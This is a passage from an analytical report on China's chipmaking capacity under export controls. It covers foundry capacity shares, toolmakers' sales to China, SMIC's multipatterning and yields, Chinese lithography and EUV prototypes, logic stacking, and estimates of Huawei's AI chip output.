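The count also combines memory and logic chips. Japan's entire share at 16 nm and below came from a memory venture with American companies, and South Korea's lead in advanced wafers partly reflects its large memory industry. A country could therefore gain much "advanced" capacity without being able to make AI processors.

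### China's share in the newest figures

*Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026), by the French market research firm Yole Group, puts China's share of the world's foundry capacity in 2025 at more than 26%. Yole uses "foundry" broadly, and its list of companies includes memory makers and firms that manufacture only their own chips.

TrendForce's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023) also gave China 26%, but it put Taiwan at 46%. Yole's figure for Taiwan is about 23%, according to Notebookcheck's *China's foundry capacity set to hit 30 percent by 2030*. TrendForce probably leaves out memory makers and firms that make only their own chips, which would raise the share of Taiwan, the home of TSMC.

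TrendForce has also published separate figures for older and advanced nodes. The figures for older nodes appear in TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023).

| Foundry capacity | Country or region | 2023 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes | Taiwan | 46% | 41% |
| All nodes | South Korea | 12% | 10% |
| Older nodes (about 28 nm and above) | Taiwan | 49% | 42% |
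| Older nodes (about 28 nm and above) | China | 29% | 33% |
| Advanced nodes (16/14 nm and below) | Taiwan | 68% | 60% |

These figures can't all come from the same count, because Taiwan's share of all capacity in 2023 is lower than its share of either older or advanced capacity, and the overall share has to lie between those two. TrendForce presumably changed its method or its list of companies between the two reports. A difference of three or four percentage points between two of these estimates is therefore weak evidence of what anyone has built.

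China's share of advanced capacity is harder to find, but a later TrendForce forecast sets an upper limit. SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) reports that TrendForce expects Taiwan to have about 55% of advanced capacity by 2030 and the United States about 28%. That leaves about 17% for China, South Korea, Japan and Europe together. Samsung's fabs in South Korea will account for much of that, so TrendForce must expect China's share of advanced capacity to be far below its share of capacity for older chips.

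Yole estimates that China earns about 6% of the world's chip revenue, less than a quarter of its share of capacity. Low prices for simple chips explain some of the gap. Yole also counts revenue by the home country of the company that sells the chip, so when an American firm orders chips from a fab in Shanghai and sells them, the fab counts toward China's capacity and the sales count toward American revenue.

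TSMC's 75% share of foundry revenue is similarly hard to interpret, because it reflects the high prices of scarce AI chips as well as the number sold. SMIC has narrowed the gap with Samsung, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung's weak sales may partly explain this.

Wafer counts have also become a poorer guide to the industry as AI has grown. Yole notes that the current boom uses relatively few wafers for the revenue it generates, because demand is concentrated on advanced nodes. I-Connect007 reports that SEMI expects capacity at 7 nm and below to rise from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. Even then, it would be only about an eighth of all 300 mm capacity. China could therefore have a quarter of the world's wafer capacity but almost none of the capacity at 7 nm and below.

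The number of chips produced is even less informative, because a chip worth a few cents counts the same as an AI processor worth thousands of dollars. Larger Chinese manufacturers produced 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015 (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*).

### Forecasts and how they have fared

SEMI builds its forecasts by adding up the planned machines and output of 1,612 fabs and production lines, including 150 future ones to which it assigns different chances of opening. This method is good at picking up fabs already under construction, but it is less suited to predicting the effects of a change in government rules, since companies base their plans on the existing rules.

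SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) forecasts that world 300 mm capacity will grow by 7% in 2026 and about 8% a year from 2027 to 2029. It also forecasts that spending on equipment for 300 mm fabs will reach a record $149 billion in 2026, keep growing until 2029, dip by 6% in 2030 and recover in 2031.

Yole forecast in 2025 that China's share of foundry capacity would reach 30% by 2030. SemiMedia reports that the research firm IDC expects China's capacity to pass Taiwan's by 2028. IDC assumes that American controls will keep Chinese firms away from the leading edge and push their investment into older nodes. Neither forecast accounts for a cutoff of tools for making older chips, which could slow the expansion.

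In March 2023, a few months after the American controls began, SEMI forecast that China's share of 300 mm capacity would rise from 22% in 2022 to 25% in 2026, or 2.4 million wafers a month. It too thought the controls would push China towards older chips. Part of this forecast can be checked. The 2026 figures imply a world total of 9.6 million wafers a month, very close to the 9.7 million implied by SEMI's later forecast. SEMI also expected China to lead, and China does lead its current ranking, although that ranking covers all wafer sizes.

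Other forecasts were too low, or their publishers later changed how they counted. In May 2023 TrendForce expected China's share to rise from 24% that year to as much as 26% in 2026, according to Taipei Times (2023). By December it put China's share at 26%. Chinese companies can't have added three years' worth of capacity in seven months, so some of the increase must come from different definitions or better data.

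Yole's estimate of China's share of capacity rose even faster, from 21% in 2024, according to SemiWiki, to above 26% a year later. If world capacity grew by 5%, Chinese capacity would have had to grow by about 30% in one year to reach that share. Some of the increase may be real, but Yole probably revised its data as well.

Khan and Flynn projected that export controls on chipmaking tools would cut Chinese firms' share of world capacity to 10.6%. That projection hasn't had a fair test, because suppliers kept selling China machines for making older chips. China's total capacity has grown rapidly under the controls that governments did adopt. Supporters can reply that these controls were meant to hold back China's production of advanced chips, and its share of all wafers doesn't show whether they did.

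Beijing's target was less accurate than the analysts' forecasts. The government wanted China to make 70% of its chips by 2025, and Khan and Flynn estimated that the figure was about 15% in 2018. They divided the $24 billion revenue of Chinese chip companies by the $155 billion of chips that China consumed. But the first number leaves out foreign companies' fabs in China, and the second includes chips that left the country again inside phones and computers. Correcting either one would raise the percentage, so changing the definition alone can greatly change China's measured "self-sufficiency".

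### Toolmakers' sales to China

Tool purchases are an earlier sign of what China will be able to make, since a fab needs its machines before it can produce anything. A report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking tools in 2024, or 39% of the main suppliers' revenue, according to NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* (2026). China had at most about a quarter of the world's capacity, so it was buying to expand rapidly, or buying early in case it lost access later.

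China accounted for 34.1% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the year to March 2026 and about 33% of ASML's in 2025, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). ASML expects China's share of its revenue to fall to about 20% in 2026.

Figures from a single quarter can be misleading. The ASML figures in the next table come from Taipei Times (2025), Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) and TrendForce (2026).

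| Quarter | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 36% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% |

ASML's regional breakdown covers sales of machines, while its 20% forecast covers all sales, including servicing, so the two are slightly hard to compare. If China's shares of machine sales in the first two quarters applied to everything ASML sold, Chinese customers would have spent about €3.0 billion in those six months and would need to account for nearly 23% of second-half sales to bring the year to 20%. ASML kept its forecast in October, so it presumably expected China's share to recover.

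The fall in China's share of ASML's sales from 33% to 20% also exaggerates the drop in Chinese purchases. ASML sold €32.7 billion of goods and services in 2025, and China's 33% was about €10.8 billion. In July ASML forecast sales of €43 billion to €45 billion for 2026 (ASML, 2026), and 20% of the midpoint is €8.8 billion. Sales to China would therefore fall by just under a fifth, while China's share would fall by about two-fifths. The difference is mostly due to customers elsewhere, especially memory makers in South Korea and TSMC in Taiwan, buying far more machines.

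In an interview about ASML's second-quarter results, finance chief Roger Dassen said that Chinese demand was moving in step with the rest of the world and that the extra demand came mainly from makers of logic chips for Chinese customers (ASML, 2026). In October, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said he expected new fabs in China to support demand in 2027 and beyond (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). So the low share in early 2026 is poor evidence that China has stopped needing ASML's machines, or that the controls have stopped it buying them.

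SEMI still expects China to spend more on fab equipment than any other country in 2026. This is compatible with China's small share of ASML's sales, because ASML can't sell EUV machines there and they make up a large part of what its other customers buy. SEMI's spending figures should also include tools that Chinese fabs buy from Chinese suppliers, which don't appear in import statistics.

Analysts at the bank JPMorgan estimate that if the MATCH Act made ASML stop more of these sales, the company's revenue could be 10% lower than they had projected and its earnings per share about 12% lower (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). In their worst case, ASML could lose up to half of its revenue from servicing immersion DUV machines already in use.

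These estimates bear on Khan and Flynn's premise that fabs elsewhere would buy the tools China couldn't. The market in 2026 is unusually favourable to that premise. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that ASML had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter and that customers keep asking for more machines than they had forecast. ASML plans to make 30% more EUV machines in 2027 and is considering similar increases for immersion DUV. It may well find another buyer for an immersion machine it can't sell to China.

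JPMorgan's analysts nevertheless expect a net loss, which suggests they doubt that other customers would replace all the Chinese orders. The work of servicing machines already in China is especially hard to replace. The AI boom may also end before a ban does.

Separate national chip industries could also let toolmakers sell more machines than Khan and Flynn's assumption of fixed demand implies, if governments build fabs that the market doesn't need. ASML has projected that 5% to 10% of the world's fab capacity in 2030 will exist because of geopolitics, according to the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre.

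### What trade figures leave out

Customs statistics record a machine when it crosses a border. It may then go straight into production, be stored in case of future controls, or supply spare parts for other machines. A large rise in imports before a new restriction can therefore mean that China is about to make many more chips, or that it is preparing to keep making the same number.

Knowing how busy the fabs are could help tell the difference, but the estimates conflict. SemiWiki's summary of Yole's 2025 report says that fabs in China were using a smaller share of their capacity than the world average. IDC expects them to run at more than 90% of capacity, according to SemiMedia. The two estimates may cover different years and different groups of companies. If Yole is right, some of the machines China has bought are producing little so far.

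Some of the chipmaking tools China imports go to foreign companies' fabs, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, so a figure for all of China's purchases overstates what Chinese firms like SMIC have bought. Toolmakers' sales by customer would avoid this problem, but toolmakers seldom publish them in full.

Goods can also reach China through a third country, either to evade controls or for ordinary business reasons. A machine that an American company makes in Malaysia may count as a Malaysian export, so American export statistics would miss it. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor of the MATCH Act, says that Chinese buyers can easily get around the rules with front companies. Trade figures also miss AI chips that Chinese companies can use in data centres abroad, because China never imports them. Chips waiting in a Hong Kong warehouse, meanwhile, may count as exports to China although no Chinese company has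 used them.

The most important gap in the data is where a machine ends up after delivery. The same immersion DUV machine can make 28 nm chips for cars or 7 nm chips for AI. TrendForce describes how a Chinese company could buy tools for an older, unrestricted fab and then move them to another part of its group. The import record would be correct but would not show which chips the machine was making a year later.

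A rule covering all of a company's fabs would make such transfers pointless, and TrendForce says the MATCH Act moves in that direction. Under such a rule, officials would have less to work out from trade statistics because they would no longer need to know which building each machine was in.

### Dependence on Taiwan

The concentration of advanced chipmaking gives the supplier countries power over China but also leaves them exposed to it. Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, had 68% of advanced foundry capacity in 2023, and TSMC makes nearly all AI chips produced outside China. A blockade, an invasion or even a major earthquake could cut off customers of Nvidia, Apple and AMD from their main source of chips.

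The United States is particularly vulnerable. According to Yole, it is the only region whose chip companies need much more manufacturing capacity than it has at home, and it depends on Asian foundries to fill the gap. The US can use export controls to restrict whom TSMC supplies, but those controls can't replace TSMC's output if its fabs stop.

New fabs in the United States should reduce this dependence. SEMI expects equipment spending in the Americas to almost double in 2026. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, and Samsung and Intel are investing too. These projects are the main reason TrendForce forecasts that the United States will have about 28% of advanced capacity by 2030.

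But Taiwan's advanced capacity is still growing even as its share falls. SEMI forecasts that the world's capacity at 7 nm and below will grow by 14% a year until 2028. If advanced capacity grew at that rate from 2023 to 2030, it would multiply by two and a half. Taiwan's advanced fabs would then produce about twice as many wafers as in 2023, even with their share down to 55%. Losing those fabs would take more chips off the market in 2030 than in 2023.

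The new fabs would leave more advanced capacity if Taiwan's production stopped. On the same assumptions, advanced capacity outside Taiwan would be about three and a half times as large as in 2023. That might be enough to supply the most important American customers in an emergency, but only if the fabs could make the chips those customers need. Each chip design is tied to one manufacturer's process, so a spare Intel or Samsung fab could not immediately replace TSMC.

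The shift is slower for chipmaking as a whole. SemiMedia reports that IDC expects American foundry capacity to grow by 8.4% a year between 2025 and 2029, compared with 2.8% in Taiwan. But Taiwan starts from a much larger base. If those rates are applied to TrendForce's 2023 capacity shares, Taiwan would still add more than twice as much wafer capacity as the United States over the four years.

TSMC's Arizona fabs also show why it matters whether capacity is counted by location or by headquarters. The fabs are American by location and could keep running if ships couldn't reach Taiwan, but they depend on a Taiwanese company whose most experienced engineers are mostly in Taiwan. New logic fabs don't make HBM production, which South Korean firms dominate, any less concentrated.

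High costs limit how much advanced chipmaking governments can bring home. Yole estimates that one 2 nm fab now costs more than $30 billion and may cost up to $50 billion within the next decade. It counts only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as able to compete at the most advanced nodes. A government can pay one of these companies to build at home, but creating a fourth competitor is harder. Japan is trying to do so with Rapidus, a state-backed company that plans to mass-produce 2 nm chips from 2027.

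The supplier countries may also come to depend more on China for older chips. By Yole's count, China had 21% of the world's foundry capacity in 2024 but only 5% of wafer demand, and much of the extra capacity belonged to foreign firms or was open to outside customers. TrendForce expects China to have a third of capacity at older nodes by 2027. These chips run displays, cameras and power supplies, and foreign companies that order them from Chinese fabs would need time to find other suppliers. Beijing has already used rare-earth magnets as leverage and could try the same with older chips, though that would hurt its own fabs' sales.

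## Whether China can make advanced chips without imported tools

SMIC makes China's most advanced chips, mostly with imported machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV machines from ASML that the country stockpiled before export restrictions took effect. According to Fortune (2024), SMIC also used tools from Applied Materials and Lam Research to make the processor in Huawei's 2023 Mate 60 Pro, a chip more advanced than American officials had hoped China could produce. China's prospects therefore depend on how advanced a chip SMIC can make with its foreign machines and how soon Chinese toolmakers can replace them.

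### Fine lines from older machines

By the Rayleigh criterion, an immersion DUV machine can't print lines narrower than about 36 nm in one exposure, even at the theoretical minimum k₁ of 0.25. Each line also needs a gap beside it, so the pitch, the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, can't be less than about 72 nm. The finest wires in N+3, SMIC's best process, have a pitch of only 32.5 nm, according to measurements in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

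A fab can get past the limit by splitting a pattern between several masks. It prints and etches some of the lines, coats the wafer with fresh photoresist, and prints the rest in the gaps. If the second exposure lands 3 nm to one side, each of its lines is 3 nm too close to a neighbour.

For its finest layers, SMIC appears to use a method that multiplies lines without lining up a new exposure for each set:

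1. A lithography machine prints widely spaced lines, and the fab etches them into a temporary material.
2. A deposition tool covers them with a thin film, including their sides.
3. An etching tool removes the film from the flat surfaces, leaving a thin wall on each side of every line.
4. The fab removes the original lines. Two walls now stand where each line was.
5. The fab repeats steps 2 to 4 with the walls as its starting lines, which doubles the number again.

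Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC makes its transistors' fins (upright ridges of silicon) this way, starting with lines 128 nm apart and finishing with fins 32 nm apart. The walls form long, unbroken stripes, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them wherever the circuit needs a gap.

This takes longer because the wafer goes through several extra rounds of processing for a layer that an EUV machine might print in one exposure. A lithography machine that exposes a layer three times also processes a third as many wafers, so the fab needs more machines for the same output. Every extra step can also ruin some dies. If a process has 100 extra steps and each one spoils 0.1% of the dies, the fab loses almost 10% of them. However, the method shifts some of the work from lithography to deposition and etching, where Chinese toolmakers are stronger.

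### Inside the Kirin 9030

The best public evidence about SMIC's N+3 process comes from the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that Huawei released in late 2025. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the chip's process as N+3 and found it well behind the 5 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner then compared the chip with one made on N6, an older TSMC process of the same class.

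SMIC's N+3 process has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. SMIC reached this density without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which N6 uses. But TSMC's newer N3P process is about twice as dense as N+3.

A chip's manufacturing process affects its power efficiency as well as its transistor density. The fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while a low-power core in a current Apple chip draws 1 watt and runs 20% faster on integer arithmetic. The Apple core therefore does more than five times as much integer work per watt. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's core design, so it overstates how far SMIC's process is behind.

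SMIC could still make denser chips. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, and N+5 about 164 million. N+4 would need the double-doubling method on more layers, and N+5 would probably need some of the wiring placed on the back of the wafer. They consider each change plausible, but combining them is harder. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's over the next five years.

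Some Chinese commentators are more optimistic. In *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang says Chinese chip technology has begun to catch up with world-class standards "in most areas". In the same article, the economist Liu Gang concedes that advanced manufacturing still lags.

### Why large dies are harder

A process that works for phone chips may work badly for AI chips, because their dies are much larger. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that escape them is roughly:

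Yield ≈ e^(−D × A)

D is the number of fatal defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives an example based on the Kirin 9020, an earlier phone chip of 137 square millimetres, and assumes a yield of 70%. That yield implies an average of one fatal defect per 384 square millimetres. An 800-square-millimetre die would have about two on average, and only 12% of such dies would have none.

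The next table applies the formula to other die sizes and to two other assumed yields.

| Assumed yield of the 137 mm² phone chip | 400 mm² die | 665 mm² die | 800 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| 70% | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| 90% | 74% | 60% | 54% |

Huawei's 910C AI chip has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of these dies. The 910C's 2026 successor, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield.

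Ignoring waste at the edge, a wafer has room for about 106 of the larger dies or 177 of the smaller ones. By the formula, about 19 of the larger dies would work in the 70% case, compared with 62 of the smaller ones. Each smaller die holds less circuitry, but Huawei would still get about twice as much working silicon from the wafer.

In the 90% case the gain would be only about a fifth, so the explanation is convincing only if SMIC's yields are fairly poor. The formula also somewhat underestimates how many large dies are usable, because real defects tend to cluster and a designer can switch off a damaged part of an AI chip and sell the rest.

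TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that SMIC's N+3 process was not viable for data center AI chips because large dies would have low yields. Yet according to Epoch AI, Huawei was already mass-producing a version of the 950 that quarter. TechInsights may still be right about the economics, since a Chinese company that can't order from TSMC will accept costs that Nvidia would not. In May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considered smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Huawei to offset SMIC's limits.

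### How many advanced wafers?

Estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) conservatively estimated in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would be 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Five months later, Nikkei's sources said that chipmakers in China were together making fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips and hoped to reach 100,000 in one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026).

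An estimate by the bank UBS supports the lower figure. UBS puts capacity for chips at 28 or 22 nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, and Tom's Hardware infers from this that SMIC's 7 nm lines make considerably fewer.

Part of the gap may be the difference between capacity and output, because a new line can have its machines installed months before it makes many chips. SMIC reported in August 2026 that it was using 93.7% of its capacity, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). That figure covers all its nodes, so it doesn't rule out idle machines in the newest lines. Even 60,000 wafers a month would be only about 5% of the 1.1 million that SEMI's forecast implies worldwide at 7 nm and below in 2026.

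Even the low estimate would allow for many AI chips. At 62 working dies per wafer, the logic for a million Ascend 950s would need about 32,000 wafers, or less than two months' production at 20,000 a month. In the 50% case, making that logic would take more than four months. Memory is a tighter limit on Huawei's output for now, but Huawei also has to share SMIC's lines with other customers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design AI chips.

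Other companies are building advanced lines too. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, can reportedly make 7 nm-class chips and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Ahmad and Wagner say that the government made SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong. This gives China a second source of advanced chips if a new restriction or an accident stops SMIC.

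Huawei is also connected to several fabs, including PengXinWei, which runs pilot lines for it, and Dongguan Guangmao, which aims to make chips more advanced than 10 nm, according to TrendForce. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reports that its fabs could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. That seems too optimistic, at least for advanced chips, because PengXinWei's lines are described as pilot lines.

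### Chinese toolmakers, class by class

Chinese companies can already supply many of the machines in a fab. CSET used company revenues to measure these companies' shares of world sales. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) cites figures from China's semiconductor industry association on what Chinese fabs bought.

| Type of tool | Chinese share of world sales, 2024 | Chinese share of Chinese fabs' purchases, 2025 | Largest supplier country's share of world sales, 2024 |
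|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | 11% | Over 40% (all etching) | United States, 59% |
| Deposition | 7% | Over 40% (thin films) | United States, 61% |
| Polishing | Almost 11% (2023) | No figure | United States, 60% |
| Lithography | At most 4% | 18% | Netherlands, 79% |

Domestic tools made up 35% of Chinese fabs' tool purchases in 2025, up from about 10% in 2022. Naura, a Chinese company, was the world's fifth-largest toolmaker by sales in 2025, ahead of KLA. SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT all use polishing machines from Hwatsing, another Chinese company, which had hardly any of the world market in 2022.

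Chinese firms fall well below the averages for some tools. Atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time, is critical for the most advanced chips, and Chinese firms had less than 1% of that market in 2024. They had 35% of the market for dry stripping tools, which remove photoresist, but most of that belonged to Mattson, an American company that a Chinese state investor bought in 2016. China is strongest in testing tools for simple chips, where it has 69% of the market, but those tools are much easier to make.

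The 18% figure for lithography is hard to believe if it is a share of sales by value. ASML alone sold China about €10.8 billion of goods and services in 2025, so an 18% share would probably put Chinese companies' sales of lithography machines well above €1 billion. In December 2025, the state-owned company SMEE won a contract for one lithography machine at about $16 million. At that price, even €1 billion would buy about 70 machines. The association may have counted machines rather than their value. Most of the machines were for older chips or packaging.

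Market shares can also understate progress. CSET's figures leave out tools that a company builds only for its own fabs, and they count past sales, not tools still in development. Since the end of 2025, Chinese fabs have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. This requirement gives local toolmakers customers and practice, even if their machines aren't as good as foreign ones.

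Despite these numbers, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the software company Empyrean described China's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak" in March 2026. Chinese toolmakers also buy parts abroad. Patel and colleagues point out that suppliers in countries without matching export controls, such as Switzerland, can still sell them critical components.

### A Chinese DUV machine with German lenses

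SMEE's best machine on the market prints 90 nm-class features. In 2023, SMEE announced an immersion machine for 28 nm chips, but no fab has put it to use. Yuliangsheng, a start-up that grew out of SiCarrier, has got further with its own immersion machine, which SMIC began testing in 2025. The Financial Times compared the design to an ASML model from 2008.

In July 2026, Potkin reported for Reuters that a state-owned Shanghai company, Aishengna, had begun making immersion lithography machines. It has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML installs about 130 a year. Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* gives a higher target of 12 by the end of the year for Yuliangsheng. The machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class features in one exposure and can make 7 nm chips with several exposures.

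Nobody has published the machine's speed or accuracy. JPMorgan's analysts told clients that making a few machines was different from making ones that run reliably through thousands of wafers. The first deliveries are for testing, so they will add little to chip output in 2026.

The machine also depends on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that it uses lenses from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and industry sources told the newspaper that such parts may turn up on China's second-hand market. Used lenses might be enough to build five machines, but they are a poor basis for building hundreds. Many other critical components come from Japan, and delays in getting them have reportedly limited production in 2026.

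Huawei is trying to solve this by investing in Chinese suppliers of optics and other parts, and by persuading fabs to test unproven machines. A Bernstein analyst told the Financial Times that Huawei was playing "a project management role". Persuading fabs may matter as much as the money, because a fab loses production whenever a machine it is testing on its line fails.

### The EUV prototype

EUV machines are much harder to build. ASML's light source heats droplets of tin with a laser until they give off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

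In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025. TrendForce relays that the builders included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips, and according to Tom's Hardware, it still hadn't exposed a wafer by August 2026. In October, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026).

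The brightness of the light determines how fast a machine can work. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts, and in October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. At 15 watts, exposing a wafer would take roughly 40 times as long as with ASML's source.

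The EUV mirrors, which ASML gets from Zeiss, may be the bigger obstacle. According to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, if such a mirror were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car. Chinese suppliers reportedly can't yet make mirrors this smooth.

Forecasts differ partly because they are about different things:

| Who | What they expect | When |
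|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| Reuters' sources | The same | 2030 is more realistic |
| Langdao Silex | A commercial light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| Forecasters on Metaculus | A Chinese fab using EUV in volume production | 87% chance before 2033 |
| Experts interviewed by the Korea Herald | A viable Chinese EUV machine | Doubtful before late 2036 |

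The Metaculus figure comes from 51 people who answered the forecasting site's question *Will a Chinese fab have a volume production process that uses EUV*. The Korean experts appear in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalls that China attracted attention some years ago by announcing a DUV machine, but he has not heard of anyone using it in mass production. He thinks China may publicise prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless.

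The experts may mean a machine that could compete commercially, whereas Beijing might run a slow one at a loss. The Metaculus figure is therefore less implausible than their doubts suggest. But ASML needed nearly two decades after its own prototype to make EUV work in production, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese engineers may be faster because they know the technology works and have ASML machines to study. Still, to make the first chips in 2028, they would have to solve the mirror problem within about two years, and even 2030 would be quick.

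### Stacking logic instead of shrinking it

Huawei plans to get by without EUV by stacking logic vertically, a method it calls LogicFolding. A designer splits one block of logic between two dies, and a packaging plant bonds them face to face with thousands of tiny copper contacts. This fits more transistors into the same footprint. Some signals also travel a shorter distance because they pass between the layers instead of across the die, which saves power and lets the chip run faster.

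Huawei planned to use a partial, two-layer version of its chip stacking in a phone chip in 2026. It reports that this raises density by 54% and cuts power use by 41%. The first Ascend chip to use stacking is due in 2030, and Huawei says the technique will let it match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

That claim is based on counting the transistors in every layer but the area of only one. Ahmad and Wagner put Huawei's planned density for 2031 at 295 million transistors per square millimetre on this basis. The same method gives about 460 million for an AMD chip from 2026, because TSMC can also stack dies and each of its dies is denser than Huawei's.

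Stacking also lowers yields. If 70% of phone dies work and a plant bonds whole wafers together without knowing which dies are bad, about half the pairs will have two good dies. For 800-square-millimetre dies, fewer than 2% of pairs will. The plant can avoid most of this loss by testing the dies and bonding only good ones, but it then has to place each die separately. The inner layer of a stack is also hard to cool, especially in an AI chip, which gives off hundreds of watts compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip.

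China does have good access to the machines for this. Epoch AI finds no export controls on:

- machines that bond whole wafers together, chiefly from EV Group of Austria
- machines that bond tested dies to a wafer, from the Dutch company Besi and Applied Materials
- tools that hold a wafer while a fab thins it, or cut it into dies
- tools that check how well the layers line up

Export controls cover the tools that fill vertical connections through the silicon with metal, and some of those that etch the holes for them. Chips with three or more layers need many of these connections, so the restrictions will matter more as Huawei adds layers. YMTC already bonds wafers together to make its flash memory, which gives China some experience to draw on. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with about 27% in the first two quarters, which suggests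 that Chinese companies are preparing to stack logic chips, though Besi doesn't say how many of the machines are for that purpose.

### How the 2020 predictions have fared

Khan and Flynn's basic technical judgments have held up well. No Chinese company makes chips with EUV, and no Chinese fab makes the most advanced chips. They were also right that immersion DUV machines sold for making older chips could make 7 nm chips, which SMIC was shipping by 2022.

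The projection that Chinese advanced production would almost disappear has not come true. In 2019, SMIC's most advanced fabs were for 14 nm chips. The company is now on its third generation of 7 nm-class chips and is sharing the process with another foundry.

But suppliers kept selling China tools, so the projection hasn't been fairly tested. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Patel and colleagues found that in September 2025 ASML could still sell certain SMIC sites a model capable of making 7 nm-class chips.

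The expectation that Chinese toolmakers would struggle still looks right for lithography, but it was too pessimistic for etching, deposition and polishing. An embargo in 2027 would hit fabs that can already buy many of their non-lithography tools in China, whereas in 2020 they could have replaced very little.

The least certain premise is that Chinese fabs couldn't keep their foreign machines running without the suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware, the fabs are already preparing for a servicing ban by hiring independent engineers and buying grey-market parts for older ASML machines. It is unclear how long that would work, but even at its target of 20 machines a year, Aishengna would need nine years to match the number China imported between 2021 and 2024.

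## How much AI computing power China can produce

Huawei makes more AI chips than any other Chinese company, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. The estimate starts from Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because Epoch AI thinks Huawei will run short of HBM before it runs short of logic dies from SMIC.

### From memory to chips

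A company with enough logic for two million chips but enough memory for one million can finish only one million. Epoch AI therefore works out how many chips Huawei could make with the memory it can get from each source. The total for 2026 is about 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025.

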